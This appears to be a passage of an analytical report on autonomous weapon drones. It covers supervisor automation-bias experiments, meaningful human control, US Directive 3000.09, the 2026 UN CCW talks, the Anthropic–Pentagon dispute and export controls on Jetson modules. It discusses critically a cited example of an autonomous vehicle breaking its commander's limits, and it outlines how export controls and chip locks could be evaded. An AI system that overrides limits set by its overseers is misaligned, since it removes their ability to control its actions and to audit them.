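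*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
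| Followed wrong AI advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were much less likely to make an error by following the AI. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group.

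Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that under-trust is far more common than over-trust. But the row probably exaggerates under-trust. Its number of rounds is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which participants had already given the AI's recommended answer and so had no reason to switch.

Trusting a machine too little can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

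If the experimental rates applied to drone supervisors, lack of time would be a bigger problem than automation bias. A supervisor who can veto targets but has time to review only three of ten would let through 70 percent of the wrong ones unreviewed. Following the AI in 8 to 18 percent of the reviewed cases would let through another 2 to 5 percent.

Real supervisors may do worse than the cadets, who answered a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake. The survey also couldn't measure how hours of uneventful monitoring affect people. After the Patriot shootdowns, a general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

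A better detector may not solve this. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people over-rely more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varies. A supervisor who has seen a thousand correct targets in a row may be poorly prepared to reject an incorrect one.

### Whether anyone could check for meaningful control

"Meaningful human control" is the most common name for what a supervisor ought to have. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues list four elements that existing definitions tend to share. An inspector could check each element at least partly.

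| Element | A possible check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trained operators with clear, reliable information | Insert false targets in exercises and count how many the operators reject | Whether they stay as alert in a long war |
| A way to intervene, with enough time to use it | Compare the time available with the time operators need | How often jamming will block the command |
| A predictable, well-tested system | Examine the trial results | Conditions outside the trials |
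| Accountability from design to retirement | Look for named decision-makers and complete records | Whether a court could convict anyone |

The first check takes some effort because an operator would have to reject 29 independent false targets without a mistake to show an error rate below 1 in 10, by the same arithmetic as for testing drones. The second check is simpler and would already rule out some arrangements, such as one person approving ten simultaneous attacks in three seconds each.

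Nobody has settled how much control is enough to be "meaningful". A rule could, for example, require that supervisors have at least ten seconds per target and reject nine in ten false ones. Without such thresholds, a requirement for meaningful control can become a formality. Hawley describes how a US requirement for "positive human control" over air defences had little effect for about 20 years because nobody defined it clearly. Officials considered it met even when human control meant little more than having somebody at the console.

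Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing control with "meaningful human command", in which the vehicle works out the details within limits set by a commander. They are clearly right that constant control is impossible when the enemy can cut the link. They also argue that constant control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful.

A log can show whether a vehicle stayed within its limits, but not always whether it was right to break them. In the paper's example, a vehicle broke a limit, and the paper presents this as good command because it served the commander's purpose. If the purpose can override the limits, an inspector can't tell from the log whether the vehicle used justified initiative or disobeyed. The commander's approval afterwards doesn't solve this, because even if it can excuse a detour, an attack can't be undone.

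The concept would be much easier to verify if it separated limits that a vehicle may adjust, such as travel time, from limits it must never cross, such as the area in which it may attack. For weapons, the second kind would have to include any requirement for human approval.

### What design can restore, and at what cost

The simplest way to gain time is to slow the attack down. A drone flying at 15 metres per second instead of 30 takes 67 seconds to cover a kilometre instead of 33, but it is easier to shoot down. Drones can also arrive one after another. If ten of them fly 300 metres apart at 30 metres per second, they reach their targets at ten-second intervals, so a supervisor can spend ten seconds on each. But the last one arrives 90 seconds after the first, and in that time a truck at 60 km/h can drive 1.5 kilometres.

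Having the drone break off an attack by default unless a human has approved it prevents unreviewed attacks when the link fails. In heavily jammed areas, this default gives up much of the benefit of onboard AI. One compromise is to allow only lock-on once the link has failed.

The US military gave up much more after the second Patriot shootdown. The Air Force took away the units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that campaign, so it hit no more friendly aircraft, but there is often too little time to ask for permission before engaging a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

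Hawley does not want people to approve every shot in all circumstances. In a mass missile attack, operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed, and the missiles would get through. A veto or automatic mode makes more sense in such an attack than over a road with civilian traffic.

Better displays cost less, but they need testing. One of Cummings and Mitchell's versions warned operators of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Under a high workload, the operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) argues that confusing displays are more likely when the military asks operators for feedback only during final testing, too late to change the basic design. The F-18 case suggests another precaution, ensuring that an order to prepare a weapon can never also fire it.

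Training can help people use the time they have. Hawley recommends practising on difficult cases until crews know when to trust the system and when to question it. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, but when he wrote, it had not substantially lengthened training. For Ukraine, longer courses would use up some of the labour that autonomy is meant to save.

The remaining option is to employ more supervisors. Giving each of ten simultaneous attacks ten seconds of attention takes 100 seconds in total. That requires four people if 30 seconds are available, or five if jamming cuts the time to 20 seconds. Either number is fewer than one pilot per drone, but many more than one person commanding all ten.

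## What governments require before such weapons are used

No treaty in force in December 2026 deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, as to any weapon, and each country decides what rules to add. One way to compare the rules and proposals is by whether they would cover a drone like the one in the Zaporizhzhia attack. By Ukraine's account, people chose a petrol station and software chose the object to hit there.

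| Rule or proposal | Status | Would it cover such a drone? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | National policy; update ordered in June 2026 | Yes, unless the Pentagon counts the site as the target |
| Russian policy | No specific limit | Only through the general laws of war |
| Ukrainian policy | A reported ban, which sources describe differently | Not if the ban only concerns attacks on people |
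| UN experts' definition | Agreed in September 2026; not binding | Probably, but the definition forbids nothing by itself |
| ICRC proposal | Proposal | Yes, and it would rule out this attack |
| Anthropic's limit | One company's condition for using its models | Only if the drone used one of those models |
| US export controls on Russia | In force | Yes, however the drone picks its target |

Russia and Ukraine have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires them to determine whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it. The protocol does not specify how to do this, and countries can keep the results secret.

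Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the protocol's duty to verify a target concerns the actual object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it until that object is known. A person can check a petrol station before launch, but not a particular tank that the software has not yet found. Part of the check must then happen in flight, and a drone without a link has only its own software to do it. Sari reads the ICRC as wanting people to complete the check before launch.

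### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is unusually detailed for a public document of this kind. It determines which weapons need approval from the Pentagon's most senior officials, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon. The steps below follow the 2023 version. The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for an update, which could change any of these steps.

1. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers by hand.
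2. Semi-autonomous weapons, including those with lock-on, need no senior review, provided that they have no mode in which they select targets themselves. If an uncrewed vehicle carries such a weapon and loses its link, the weapon must not attack anything that an operator had not already selected.
3. Some autonomous weapons are exempt too. These are mainly supervised systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The exemption also covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means against equipment, such as jamming.
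4. Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice, once before formal development and once before troops receive it. Each time, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense have to approve it.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

The second step closes a loophole, because a lock-on drone would need senior review after a software update that let it select targets. A drone that requires human approval while it has a link, but selects its own targets when jammed, would also need senior review.

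The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon has to work as intended and finish its attacks within the time and area the commander had in mind. If it can't, it has to stop or ask an operator for further input. After a software change, the developers have to retest the weapon's safety features. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

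These requirements are sensible, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. One programme could therefore run 300 trials and another 3,000, and both could argue that they had complied, even though their results would support very different claims about how often the weapon picks a wrong target.

US policy requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that this means involving people in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not controlling it manually. A person doesn't have to approve each attack, watch it or be able to stop it, so a weapon like the Harpy could in principle meet this requirement.

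"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since a missile defence and a drone over a city need different levels of human judgment. But the requirement could become a formality, as "positive human control" over air defences did. The senior review makes this less likely because named officials have to approve the weapon, but it sets no standard for how much judgment is enough.

An American version of the Zaporizhzhia drone would probably need both approvals. The Pentagon could avoid them by arguing that the drone was semi-autonomous because its operators had selected a "specific target group", the tanks at that petrol station. The directive's wording does not settle this argument, which also arises with the sensor fuzed weapon.

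### Russia, Ukraine and China

At a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the UN review conference, Russia's delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that Russia sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. He also expected such weapons to reduce harm. He called human control important but said that each state should decide what form it takes. His remarks are recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting.

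This leaves the essential term, "control", undefined. If each state decides for itself what it means, Russia can say that choosing a petrol station as a target is enough. The attack would still have to satisfy the general laws of war.

Ukraine's position is less clear, because published accounts of its rule disagree. In one version, the rule bans autonomous targeting of human beings, which would allow a drone to choose a propane tank as its target. In another, it bans AI in the final stage of any attack, which would forbid that drone but also the lock-on drones that Ukraine uses every day. The narrower version therefore fits Ukrainian practice better. Ukraine has also been cautious about international rules. It abstained in December 2024, when 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

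China supports new rules in general terms. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to evolve by learning. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would apply to hardly any weapons. It probably wouldn't cover the Zaporizhzhia drone, which apparently had no way to receive an order to stop, because nothing suggests that the drone learned during the flight.

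China's record on voluntary agreements is also mixed. It endorsed a joint declaration on military AI at a 2023 summit in The Hague, but abstained from a more practical "blueprint" a year later, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. More than 60 countries signed the blueprint, including the United States. Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed the agreement that followed.

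### What experts at the UN agreed on

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

A group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days over three years to write possible elements of an agreement, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. The non-binding report defines lethal autonomous weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and calls for human judgement and control to ensure that armies obey those laws.

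The definition excludes weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people, almost the same phrase as in the American directive. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the report was final that the phrase means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category, and the system determines which objects in it to attack, the system counts as autonomous.

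The investigators who examined the Zaporizhzhia drone found code listing kinds of object. If its operators specified only those kinds and the site, the drone was choosing targets within a category, and the definition covers it. If they had instead used a satellite picture to mark the station's two or three tanks as the group to attack, the definition would not cover it. The same drone could fly either mission, so investigators would need the mission data to tell which one it flew.

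Several countries wanted to narrow the exclusion further. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland warned of a loophole, because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon searches and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed adding the time and circumstances of the attack to the text. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", to make clear that a human had determined every target in the group. That wording would be easier to apply to a petrol station, since each tank would have to be one of the specific targets.

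States weakened the report considerably before they reached consensus on it. In August, the ICRC (2026) praised a draft that prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and that required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Brazil said afterwards that the report no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and that its prohibitions were weaker. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

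France listed other subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on how far a system may change its own mission. The United States also wanted more time to discuss when a modified weapon needs a new review. This question is important for a drone whose developers retrain its model every week, because reviewers of the first version would learn little about the fiftieth.

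Governments interpret even the agreed parts differently. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control. It also said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### The argument over a treaty

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and limits the rest. The Zaporizhzhia attack would have broken these proposed rules. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict.

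Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war for human decisions. Austria wants to keep countries from interpreting the same law in different ways, as they already do with the term "human control". Bangladesh argued more pragmatically that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security better than keeping them, and that delay lets the technology overtake whatever they have already agreed on.

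Opponents reply that existing law is enough, or that new law would be premature. India warned against stigmatising new technologies and said that countries face different security situations. The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants states to exchange information about how they apply the law. Singapore sympathises with the aim of a treaty but doubts one would work if the countries with the most capable weapons stayed out.

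Singapore's objection seems the strongest to me of these, or rather the hardest to answer from Geneva, because

 the countries whose membership matters most can each veto the text. The ban on anti-personnel mines is an imperfect precedent. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW in 1997, without the United States, Russia or China, and most of the world joined. But in 2025 several countries bordering Russia decided to leave it, which suggests how such a ban fares when a country expects to be attacked by a neighbour that never signed.

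### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 had to decide what would follow the experts' report. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the responsible committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

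Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal for a protocol was weakened. A clear majority supported it early in the week. By Thursday evening, its main verbs and nouns were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

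Much of this happened behind closed doors, and Løvold openly favours a treaty, but other accounts agree on the result. The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide whether the instrument is binding only after they have drafted it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

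The accounts differ more on who was responsible for the collapse. The Guardian's report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), attributes it to Russia. JURIST and Løvold also blame the United States. Both accounts can be right, since Russia made the final objections after the United States had helped to weaken the text.

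The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes beyond another round of discussion because it asks for an instrument. But a single country can still block the text or, if the text is agreed, block making it binding. Even if countries agree on a binding protocol, it would need 20 ratifications to enter into force and would bind only the countries that join it.

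Counts of supporters vary because they measure different kinds of support. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaigners, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. In November it counted 98 that supported or were open to a binding instrument. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. No country has a veto there, but the Assembly cannot oblige anyone to negotiate, so voting in favour commits a government to much less than accepting a treaty would.

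### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US defence department wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might also prove critical, but said that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

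The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, and that a company should not dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic went to court over this in March.

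Neither side said it wanted fully autonomous weapons running on Anthropic's models at that point. They disagreed about who should set the limit. The department has a good argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how an army fights. But "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit, because no American law bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Anthropic's limit is stricter, but it is based on how reliable the models are, so it could disappear as they improve.

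Neither position would have affected the Zaporizhzhia drone. Target selection on small drones relies on detectors with a few million parameters, which developers can download and train themselves. A company that sells access to large language models does not control these detectors. Its limit matters more for headquarters software that proposes targets for many drones, although that software would probably fall outside Anthropic's definition if a person approved each target.

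### Export controls on cheap modules

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send almost any computer or chip to Russia, and it normally refuses one. The rules therefore covered the Jetson Orin modules in Russian drones, but the modules reached Russia anyway.

The exact route these Nvidia modules take is not public, and the company says it cannot track them after a sale. One likely route is through makers of small computers in other countries. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence reported that the V2U's computer was a Chinese product built around a Jetson Orin module. Once a manufacturer has built the module into a computer and a dealer has resold that computer, the original seller may not know who owns it.

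American controls on advanced AI chips do not help much, because they target data centres. The rules of October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The lowest score that can trigger the controls is 1,600. An Orin Nano running an unpruned model at 8 bits scores 33 × 8 = 264, about a sixth of that. A threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a huge number of ordinary computers and the modules in delivery drones and factory robots.

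Large quantities would also be hard to intercept. A thousand Orin Nanos cost $399,000 at the new bulk price and, without packaging, would fit in a large suitcase. Customs officers would have to find one small, legal product among millions.

Some American politicians want advanced chips to report their location. This could work for a processor in a data centre, which is nearly always online, but a module in an attack drone never needs to go online. Nvidia could make modules stop working unless they regularly contact a server, but that would also disable farm robots and survey drones in places without a connection, and skilled users might remove the lock.

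Controls can still raise the price and delay deliveries. But by the earlier break-even formula, a module that raises a $500 drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 percent is worth up to $2,000, so a Russian buyer could pay smugglers five times the bulk price of an Orin Nano and still break even. If the price rose further, the buyer could switch to one of the much cheaper chips that already guide mass-produced FPV drones, but would have to run a smaller and probably less accurate model.
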